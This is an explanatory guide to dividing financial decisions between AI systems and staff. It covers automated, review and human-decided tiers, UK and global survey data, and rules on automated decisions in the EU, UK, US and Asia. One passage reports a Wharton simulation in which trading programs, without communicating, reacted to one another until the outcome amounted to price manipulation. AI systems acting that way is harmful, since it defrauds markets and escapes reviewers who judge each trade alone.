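# Dividing financial decisions between AI and people: tiered human oversight

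## What a tiered model is and how far finance has adopted it

Tiered human oversight divides work between artificial intelligence (AI) and staff in a financial firm. The firm sorts decisions involving AI into groups, or tiers, and sets what a person must do in each tier before a decision takes effect. Banks, lenders, insurers and brokers commonly use three tiers: the system decides alone, the system recommends and a person reviews the recommendation, or people make the decision themselves. Sisodia (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* that credit scoring and fraud detection have relied on algorithms for decades. Newer systems can also read documents, draft letters and start transactions, so firms now have many more decisions to sort.

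### Three decisions in one bank's day

The **automated tier** holds the decisions that the system makes and carries out with no person looking first. For example, suppose a card issued by an invented bank is used at an electronics shop two thousand kilometres from the café where the customer used it an hour before. The bank's fraud model scores the payment, and the system declines it while the shop's terminal is still waiting. No employee could have reviewed the payment first, because an AI authorisation decision takes under 200 milliseconds, according to *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* by PYMNTS.

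Later that morning someone applies for a £9,000 personal loan. A model estimates the chance of default and recommends approval. A loan officer notices that a third of the applicant's income is overtime pay and approves £6,000 instead. The loan belongs to the **review tier**, in which a person approves, changes or rejects the system's recommendation before it takes effect.

In the **human-decided tier**, a named person makes the decision, and AI at most gathers facts or drafts documents. For example, when a credit committee considers a £40 million loan to a construction company, software may collect the accounts and draft part of the briefing paper. The members then debate the order book and the owner's record, and the chair signs the decision by name.

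A **human in the loop** must approve each decision before it takes effect, as with the £9,000 loan. A **human on the loop** watches the system act by itself and can intervene. For example, a fraud team on the loop tracks the number of blocked cards and can switch the model off, but never sees most of the payments.

Unlike a decision, a recommendation doesn't change a customer's position until someone acts on it. The loan officer's choice of £6,000 was an **override**, a person's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If she had approved the £9,000 without reading the file, the loan would still have been recorded as reviewed, but she would have shown **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without applying one's own judgement.

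An **AI agent** is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools that change records, send messages or move money. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of British financial firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, its main worry is agents that go beyond giving information to initiate transactions, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale.

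Three tiers are a convention, and no standard fixes the number. Designers of agents often prefer five levels. Sisodia proposes a stack of five layers of work (retrieve, transform, analyse, recommend, own the decision) and, separately, a matrix of four cells, which he calls a synthesis framework and "not a regulatory standard". The matrix crosses the stakes of a decision, meaning how serious and how hard to reverse it is, with how well someone can check the AI's output independently:

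- High stakes and weak checks leave the decision with people.
- High stakes and strong checks allow the AI to recommend, but a person must sign.
- Low stakes and weak checks allow the AI to assist while staff check its output before use.
- Low stakes and strong checks allow the system to execute selected actions within limits.

Unlike the three tiers, the matrix distinguishes between recommendations that a person reviews because a mistake would be grave and those that a person reviews only because the firm has not yet built good checks. The second kind of review should be temporary.

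### Kinds of decision, single cases and single actions

A firm can attach a tier to three different things, and much confusion about oversight comes from sliding between them.

A tier can be assigned to a whole class of decisions. If the invented bank's board requires a committee to decide every company loan above £5 million, all those loans are in the human-decided tier, whoever the borrower is.

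A tier can apply to a single case. Suppose the same bank receives 10,000 personal-loan applications a month (like all the bank's figures, this one is illustrative). It might let the system decide the applications with clear scores and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer, so two people who apply for the same loan can fall into different tiers. The score at which a case passes from one tier to another is a **cut-off**, and the range between two cut-offs is the **review band**.

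A tier can also apply to a single action within a task. An agent handling a disputed card charge may read the account and draft a reply on its own but need an employee's approval before it refunds £300.

So the question "does this bank automate personal lending?" can't be answered yes or no until the person asking specifies which of these they mean. A firm building a scheme does best to start with kinds of decision, then set the cut-offs for cases, and then set an agent's permissions, because each choice limits the next. The committee should still decide on a £40 million loan, whatever its score. An agent should not be able to combine small permitted actions to gain a power that the board has withheld from it.

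### What firms want from the arrangement

Two advantages of automation are speed and consistency. Speed matters most for card payments, but loan applicants also prefer an answer in a minute to one days later. A fixed scoring model gives two identical applications the same result, while two loan officers may not. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, and all three groups ranked greater operational efficiency as the top benefit they expect by 2030.

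Labour cost pushes in the same direction. If a loan officer at the invented bank spends 12 minutes on each of the 10,000 applications, review takes 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 14 full-time people at 140 hours each. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) describes a PwC survey of more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms, almost eight in ten of whom expect their workforce to shrink by at least a fifth within five years. They made this forecast under pressure to show savings, and 77% of those surveyed said that most of their AI investments were producing no measurable return.

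The wish for a safety buffer weighs against both. Someone who reviews a decision before it takes effect can stop a wrong one while it is still cheap to correct, and staff who regularly decide cases can take over when the system fails. When institutions buy their systems from the same supplier, one failure can affect several of them at once. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the example of a faulty software update. A bank that had saved money by dismissing the 14 loan officers would have nobody to process that week's applications by hand.

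### The dispute over routine review

Some firms want a person on every consequential decision. *Banks split on human oversight of AI models*, an undated Risk.net report, says that Stephen Hsu, head of model risk management at Pacific Western Bank, would not want an unsupervised model to make automated decisions and expected regulators to feel the same. Lloyd Scholz, chief technology officer of the insurer Markel, told Computer Weekly that a human in the loop "remains crucial, especially in regulated settings". The largest trading houses appear to agree. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself.

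There are good reasons for this position. Someone has to answer to the customer and the regulator, and that is easier for a person who saw the case. A reviewer can also notice facts that the model never received or gave too little weight, such as the overtime pay in the £9,000 application. Finally, a model's error repeats in every similar case until somebody finds it, whereas an officer's error affects only the cases she handles.

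Other firms regard routine review as slow and of little value. Their simplest argument is that there is too much to review. Software engineering is the financial industry's most mature use of AI, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that AI now writes so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the British technology trade body techUK, lists "human oversight at scale" among the problems that firms are still working through. According to Sisodia, staff in fraud departments already set thresholds, investigate exceptions and watch for drift in the model instead of inspecting every item.

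Some also suspect that many reviewers do not really review. The FCA's examples of good practice, summarised by National Law Review in *AI in UK Financial Services*, include meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. Even a careful reviewer would miss some failures. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs, without communicating, reacted to one another until the result amounted to price manipulation. A person approving those trades one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong with any of them.

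The two sides are closer than they sound, since hardly anyone wants a clerk to approve card payments or a model to lend £40 million unaided. They disagree about the decisions in between, where much depends on the **catch rate**, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, which a firm can measure for itself. The 2,000 hours may be worthwhile if reviewers catch most of the errors, but if they catch few, the bank's decisions are delayed with very little gain in safety.

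### How far firms have gone

The best evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms four times since 2019. The 2024 edition is dated but still useful because it covered every type of AI and counted use cases, the separate purposes for which a firm uses AI. The 118 firms that answered reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their use cases, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of those, 24% (about 13% of all use cases) were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone while people handled the critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all use cases.

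Its successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. The survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents, and 80% of those firms used agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the levels of autonomy that these firms reported. The last column of the table matches each level to the nearest of the three tiers, which is an interpretation and not part of the survey.

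| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Share of firms | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs or recommends; people decide and execute | 80% | Review or human-decided |
| Rule-bound execution | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Automated |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | Automated for some actions, review for others |
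| Broad autonomy | Initiates and executes actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Automated |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many firms run agents at several levels. The 2% that made headlines is about two of the 105 firms. The 46% deserves at least as much attention, because an agent that executes actions within preset rules, presumably without anyone approving each one, already works in the automated tier, however narrow the rules are.

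This 2% can't be compared with the 2% from 2024 to judge whether adoption has changed, because the older figure is a share of use cases across all AI, while the newer one is a share of firms and covers only agents. The middle categories also differ, since "semi-autonomous" in 2024 described which cases went to a person and "conditional autonomy" in 2026 describes which actions go to a person. Neither figure measures the share of decisions that are automated. A fraud model applied to millions of card payments counts as a single use case, so the automated tier may hold a far larger share of a bank's decisions than either survey suggests.

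Firms are most careful about letting agents move money. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The share for automated messages to customers was 16%, or 34% counting plans.

The survey has limits. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, and that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector. Firms with more AI to report may also have been readier to fill in a voluntary form. Large firms weigh heavily in the totals: the ten respondents with the most AI ran 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes. (Materiality is how much harm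 a system could do to customers, the firm or markets if it performed badly.)

Surveys elsewhere give different numbers, partly because their questions differ. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of industry respondents worldwide were adopting agents, more than half of them still at the pilot stage. Its sample had 203 young financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies in seven sectors, including finance. For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said that their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes with no human approval. The 46% in the table is a fairer comparison for these figures than the British 2%, because the question combined rule-bound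 action with full autonomy. The respondents were also managers reporting what they believed their teams were running. In the same survey, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking it, and 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision.

British firms watch their systems less closely after launch than before it. Lewis Silkin reports that human approval and review before deployment were common in the 2026 survey, while DIGIT reports that only around half of firms used ongoing monitoring and around half used periodic review. This is a serious gap for systems in the automated tier, because monitoring is often the only human oversight they have once they are running.

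## Decisions the law reserves for people or opens to challenge

A firm that sorts its decisions into tiers can't place all of them freely. The first step is to go through the list of decisions and mark those whose tier the law partly fixes. Hardly any statute hands a retail financial decision wholly to a person. Most allow automation and attach conditions to it, and those conditions fall into four kinds:

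- A person before the decision: the firm must keep a human in the loop, which closes the automated tier.
- A person on request afterwards: the system may decide, but the customer can then have someone look at the case again.
- Reasons only: the firm must explain the outcome but need not offer a person.
- General oversight: staff must be able to monitor, correct and stop the system, but no individual customer can call for a review.

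Several of these rules can apply to one loan, and they differ greatly in how much staff time they require. Suppose the invented bank's system refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 applications each month, and one refused applicant in twenty asks for a person to reconsider. If each of those 150 cases takes half an hour, staff spend 75 hours a month on them. Reviewing every application beforehand would take 2,000 hours.

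The rules also differ in legal weight. Statutes, regulations and court rulings bind a firm, but drafts do not. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator expects, and a firm that ignores it may face closer supervision, though it usually isn't penalized just for ignoring the guidance.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so refusing someone a personal loan is significant enough to count.

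A firm may automate such a decision only if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself contain suitable safeguards. An automated decision may use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or on a legal basis of substantial public interest, a restriction that matters a good deal to life insurers.

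The contract exception covers a lender's automated decisions only if automation is "necessary", a term European data protection authorities read narrowly in guidelines they adopted in 2018. In their view, automation isn't necessary if the firm could achieve the same result in a less intrusive way, though they accepted that high volume can make routine human involvement impractical. That gives a bank a fair argument if it handles 10,000 applications a month, but almost no argument if it handles 50. If the bank relies on consent instead, applicants must be free to refuse, so in practice it needs a manual route for those who do.

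Article 22 applies to approvals as well as refusals, because an automatic approval creates a contract, which is a legal effect. A lender could automate its approvals and send every likely refusal to an officer. This would avoid most disputes, since few people contest a loan they wanted, but the automatic approvals would still need to fall under one of the three exceptions.

Fraud controls are harder to classify. Freezing a customer's account for a month is much more likely to count as a significant effect than declining one card payment. A phone call can often undo the declined payment, but the freeze may leave the customer unable to pay the rent.

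The wording of Article 22 has been under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and technology laws. It would have let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision, which would have resolved the lenders' difficulty in their favour. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier.

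Member states seem to have resisted the proposed change to Article 22. On 20 February 2026, the presidency of the Council, the body in which their governments negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026). According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that had campaigned for the change's removal, it appeared to have been dropped from the draft under discussion. The original Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment, so a firm should build its scheme around the original and check for an adopted text before relaxing any part of it.

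### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that are *solely* automated, but it can still apply to a model's score when somebody else makes the decision. The EU's highest court closed much of this potential loophole in its first ruling on the article, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

SCHUFA sells banks scores that predict, among other things, whether a person will repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection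 commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank would owe her one but couldn't give it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

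The Court answered by taking the conditions of Article 22 in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's future ability to pay, as the law firm Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data with nobody weighing the individual case, so this condition gave little trouble.
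3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the Court looked at what banks did with the scores. An insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

The Court then considered the argument that a score merely prepares a decision. It reasoned that, with three parties involved, accepting this argument would create a risk of circumvention and leave a gap in the applicant's protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court concluded that scoring is an automated decision, prohibited in principle, insofar as the agency's clients give the score a determining role in granting credit.

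The Court did not ban credit scores. It left the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how firms use a score, not how an agency produces one. The Court also did not give a percentage at which a score becomes decisive.

When a bank buys credit scores from an agency, much now depends on how closely its officers follow them. Suppose 100 applicants in a month score below the invented bank's usual cutoff. If officers refuse 98 of them, the score is plainly decisive. If they check payslips and rent records and lend to 30, the agency has a much better argument that its score was one piece of evidence among several. The agency has more at stake than the bank because it usually has no contract with the applicant and so can't easily use the contract exception.

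The case concerned an outside agency, and the Court did not rule on a bank whose own model makes recommendations to its officers. But the reasoning extends naturally to that situation. If officers accept nearly every recommendation without examining it, the bank's decisions may well be solely automated in law, even if it has a formal tier of human review.

### What an explanation has to contain

Where Article 22 applies, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about a phone plan costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the plan based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* on the Swiss legal site CDBF.

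The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the firm to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general account of how credit models work is not enough, because it leaves out the customer's own case. Providing the formula is not enough either, because hardly anyone could use it. The Court suggested that a firm could instead show how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

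In such an explanation, the invented bank might tell an applicant that the model counted €640 a month in existing loan repayments against her, and that it would have recommended approval if they had been below €400. She can check those figures against her own records and may find an error, such as a loan that she paid off in March but the model still counted.

Trade secrets don't defeat the right to an explanation. A firm that believes an explanation would expose protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. The bank should therefore settle with its model supplier, before signing, which facts it may pass on to a refused applicant, because it can't negotiate this after a complaint arrives.

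### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws apply to decisions that Article 22 does not cover. One, the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" products, but not mortgages. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer may ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

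Article 22 applies only when the process is solely automated, so it doesn't apply if an officer truly considers each file. The directive uses the word "involves", so it covers even that officer's decisions if a model helped to assess the applicant. If the bank were lending in France or Ireland, the applicant whose £9,000 request the officer cut to £6,000 would still have the right to a review. A directive takes effect through national law, so the bank must look up the exact procedure in each country where it lends.

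The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, two of which directly concern finance: evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Neither entry covers loans to companies, motor insurance or home insurance.

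Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Firms that use such a system must assign oversight to staff with suitable competence, training and authority. These rules don't require a person to approve each loan. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so a lender could meet the article with a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

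The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU institutions separated the AI Act amendments from the slower GDPR proposals so that they could postpone the duties before that date, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Ambassadors of the member states confirmed the agreed text on 13 May 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and the two kinds of insurance, now start on 2 December 2027.

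The delay does not apply to Article 22 or the consumer-credit rules, so a lender that waits until late 2027 to arrange human review will already have been breaking those laws for some time.

### The United Kingdom and meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but later loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A firm no longer has to fit an ordinary automated decision into one of three exceptions. It can rely on nearly any lawful ground for processing personal data if it tells the person about the decision and lets them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive data.

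For a British personal loan, the law allows the automated tier but requires a person to intervene on request. Those duties apply only if the decision is solely automated, which the Act's addition to the statute defines as having "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may make regulations describing what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

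The Act gives no checklist. The European authorities' guidelines of 2018 are not binding on British firms, but they had already addressed the same problem and warned against "token" involvement. Read together with the wording of the Act, they suggest four questions about any review tier:

- Does the person take part before the decision takes effect? Designing the model, choosing the cut-off and auditing last month's refusals are all useful, but none of them is involvement in deciding this applicant's case.
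- Can the person change the outcome? An officer who needs a director's signature for every override has little real power, and neither does one whose bonus falls with each departure from the model.
- Does the person know enough? Reviewers have to understand what the score measures and must see relevant facts beyond it.
- Does the person actually weigh the case?

A loan officer who spends 12 minutes with the payslips, the credit file and the main reasons for the model's recommendation, and who can approve the loan even if the model recommends refusal, is clearly meaningfully involved. An employee who types the applicant's income into a form and reads out the answer clearly isn't, because the system makes the decision. A supervisor who confirms 200 refusals with one click at the end of the afternoon isn't meaningfully involved either.

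Other cases are disputable. Suppose officers at the invented bank see the full file but have only 90 seconds to review it. That may be enough for an application with one obvious defect but far too little for a self-employed applicant with three sources of income. A high rate of agreement with the model doesn't show whether the review is adequate, because officers could agree with 99% of recommendations either when the model is excellent or when they have stopped reading the files. The catch rate distinguishes these situations much better because it counts only wrong recommendations.

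Under both the EU and the UK regulation, whoever controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance. The bank therefore needs to record what the officer saw and why she made her decision. A database field that reads "reviewed: yes" is very weak evidence.

If a court finds that the human review had no substance, the decisions were automated from the start, and thousands of customers should have received information and a way to challenge them. A sensible precaution is to offer human reconsideration to refused applicants in the review tier as well. On the illustrative figures above, this would take about half a month of one employee's time, and it protects the bank if its reviews turn out to be less thorough than it believed.

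### The United States requires reasons

American federal law has no counterpart to Article 22. A lender may let a model refuse a personal loan, and the applicant has no general right to human review. However, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires a creditor that takes "adverse action" to tell the consumer why or tell them that they may ask why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the creditor 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant.

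Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is specific enough, provided that it was among the principal reasons. A bank can't lawfully refuse credit using a model too opaque to yield those reasons, however accurate its predictions. The duty to give reasons therefore limits which models can enter the automated tier.

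If software scores an application and an officer then refuses it on judgement, the official commentary to Regulation B requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passed the score but was refused because the officer doubted his overtime pay, the refusal letter should give that doubt as the reason. The bank can do this only if the officer records her reason when she decides. Under the same US rules, the offer of £6,000 on the £9,000 application would have been a counteroffer, and the bank would have had to give reasons for refusing the larger sum unless the applicant accepted the smaller one.

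The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 explaining that creditors using complex algorithms are not exempt from the duty to give reasons. Nor can they tick the nearest reason on the sample form if the true one is missing. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so firms should be wary of citing its older papers as current policy. The circulars only interpret the Act and Regulation B, which bind creditors whether or not the circulars remain in place.

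A separate federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a firm to notify consumers when it relies on a consumer report to refuse them credit or insurance or to offer them worse terms. Consumers can then dispute errors in the report, but this does not give them a right to have an employee of the lender reconsider the decision.

Some states go further. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making require compliance from 1 January 2027 and cover lending among other significant decisions. They apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. This is close to the European and British test. A business must generally let people opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer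 who can overturn the decision. The regulations have limited effect on banking because California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy and credit-reporting laws already cover.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that provided for appeals of adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to reconsider the terms. Lenders with customers in Colorado should work from the current statute, not summaries of the 2024 version.

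Federal bank supervisors focus on how banks manage their models. In April 2026 the three main agencies replaced their 15-year-old guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with the standing to get a model changed, but it does not require a person to review individual decisions.

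A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover through its own risk management and governance, so the exclusion is not permission to use these systems without controls. Conventional statistical models and other AI remain in scope. If the invented bank were American and large enough, the guidance would apply to its default model, while the bank's own rules would govern the agent that reads the documents and drafts the refusal letter.

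SR 26-2 is also weak as a source of duty. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance won't bring supervisory criticism, though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor control of models. More may follow. The bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

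### Singapore, India and Hong Kong

The recent documents from Asian regulators are guidance, and nearly all of their content concerns general oversight. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Breaching an MAS guideline is not in itself an offence, but MAS can consider the breach when judging how risky an institution is.

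Institutions should have their governance in place from 7 October 2027, with an inventory of AI uses and a way of assessing risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2028 as the date for controls over the life of a system and the staff and technology to support them. The later date also applies to human oversight.

MAS expects controls to grow with risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that AI used for credit decisions or insurance underwriting calls for closer scrutiny, while basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. Press accounts of the guidelines do not suggest that refused customers have a right to see a person. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need additional guidance.

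The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), published for comment in June, was more specific about what overseers must be able to do. It explicitly covered automated decisions and called for ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including a **kill switch**, a control that immediately stops a system from acting. People with enough expertise to challenge the model's outputs and decisions were to review them periodically for anomalies. The draft also named automation bias and decision fatigue as risks that the oversight arrangements had to address. Customers talking to an AI system were to be able to switch to a human on request.

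The headline of ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) slightly overstated the draft's requirement for human oversight. The draft accepted a human in the loop, a human on the loop or another form of oversight, so a lender could have automated loan decisions under it. The option to switch to a person was for help during a conversation, which is much less than a right to have someone reconsider a refusal.

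The Reserve Bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. It keeps human oversight, kill switches, regular reviews of outputs and measures against blind reliance, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. It sets no implementation date and no uniform standard for kill switches or oversight, though some respondents had asked for such a standard. In June, Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who runs the Indian Governance and Policy Project, had told ThePrint that lending models needed a common high-risk rating. He also said that too much was being left to the institutions, and the final version leaves them at least as much discretion.

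The Reserve Bank of India is stricter about newer technology. Models that generate content, or that can use tools and act on their own, need additional safeguards, including human oversight and verification of outputs (Kumari, 2026, *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*). American supervisors had left those systems out of SR 26-2 seven months earlier. A bank that operates in both countries would do well to apply the Indian safeguards to its agents everywhere, since SR 26-2 gives it no alternative standard.

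The clearest demand for human review in advance comes from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates brokers and asset managers. Its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, a firm should have a human in the loop who checks the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. This check matters because a language model can invent a dividend or a credit rating in fluent prose, and the client is unlikely to notice.

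The circular took effect immediately. It is not legislation, but the SFC can consider a firm's failure to follow it when judging whether the firm is fit to hold a licence. The circular covers only language models used in a licensed firm's regulated activities, so it doesn't apply to a bank's credit-scoring model.

### Marking the list

The table applies these rules to five kinds of decision. "Person on request" means human reconsideration after the decision, and "oversight" means general oversight of the system. The entries for the EU, the UK and the US are based on binding law, while those for the three Asian jurisdictions are based on guidance. The table leaves out other financial rules that may assign a decision to a named person, such as rules on reporting suspicious activity.

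| Decision | EU | UK | US | Singapore | India | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | Person on request, with an explanation; oversight from 2 December 2027 | Person on request if solely automated | Specific reasons for refusal; human appeal in some state rules | Oversight, stricter for credit | Oversight, override and kill switch | Outside the SFC circular |
| Life or health insurance for an individual | Person on request if solely automated; strict limits on health data; oversight from 2 December 2027 | Person on request if solely automated; strict limits on health data | Notice if the insurer relied on a consumer report | Oversight, stricter for underwriting | Outside the Reserve Bank's guidance for insurers | Outside the SFC circular |
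| Card payment or account blocked for suspected fraud | Article 22 if the effect is significant; outside the AI Act's credit category | Person on request if the effect is significant | No general right to a person | Oversight in proportion to risk | Oversight, override and kill switch | Outside the SFC circular |
| £40 million loan to a company | Outside Article 22, the directive and Annex III | Outside Articles 22A to 22D | Reasons on written request | Oversight in proportion to risk | Oversight, override and kill switch | Outside the SFC circular |
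| Investment advice written by a language model | Article 22 if solely automated and significant | Person on request if solely automated and significant | No general right to a person | Oversight in proportion to risk | Oversight where a bank uses the model | Person checks the output before the client receives it |

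## Sorting kinds of decision into tiers

The legal rules settle few tiers outright, so the invented bank must choose most of them itself. It needs a method that an auditor could repeat with much the same result.

### The order of work

1. List the decisions.
2. Rate each one against fixed criteria, as if the system would act with nobody looking first.
3. Apply the legal limits already marked on the list.
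4. Assign a tier.
5. Write down the reason and name an owner.

An industry handbook published in Singapore in March 2026 has similar early stages. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the handbook covers finding where a firm uses AI, assessing how material each use is and building an inventory.

Listing the decisions takes longer than people expect because firms' names for their lines of business are too broad. "Personal lending" includes at least six decisions: approving a loan, refusing it, offering a smaller sum, setting the rate, granting a payment holiday and sending an account to debt collectors. A mistake in each one hurts someone different. A practical test is to finish the sentence "the bank decides to…" and split the entry if the answer contains "or".

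Firms also overlook decisions when nobody thinks of the tool as a model. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026 gives the example of a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices. The draft treats the spreadsheet as a model once its output sets lending rates or credit terms, even if it looks like basic arithmetic. Under the draft, a bank should not use any model missing from its inventory.

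Rating each decision as if nobody were checking it measures inherent risk, which exists before any controls, rather than residual risk, which remains after them. The draft guidelines that Singapore's MAS issued in November 2025 asked firms to evaluate both, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. If the bank's raters score loan refusals as low-risk because an officer checks each one, a manager looking for savings could later cite that score as grounds for removing the officer.

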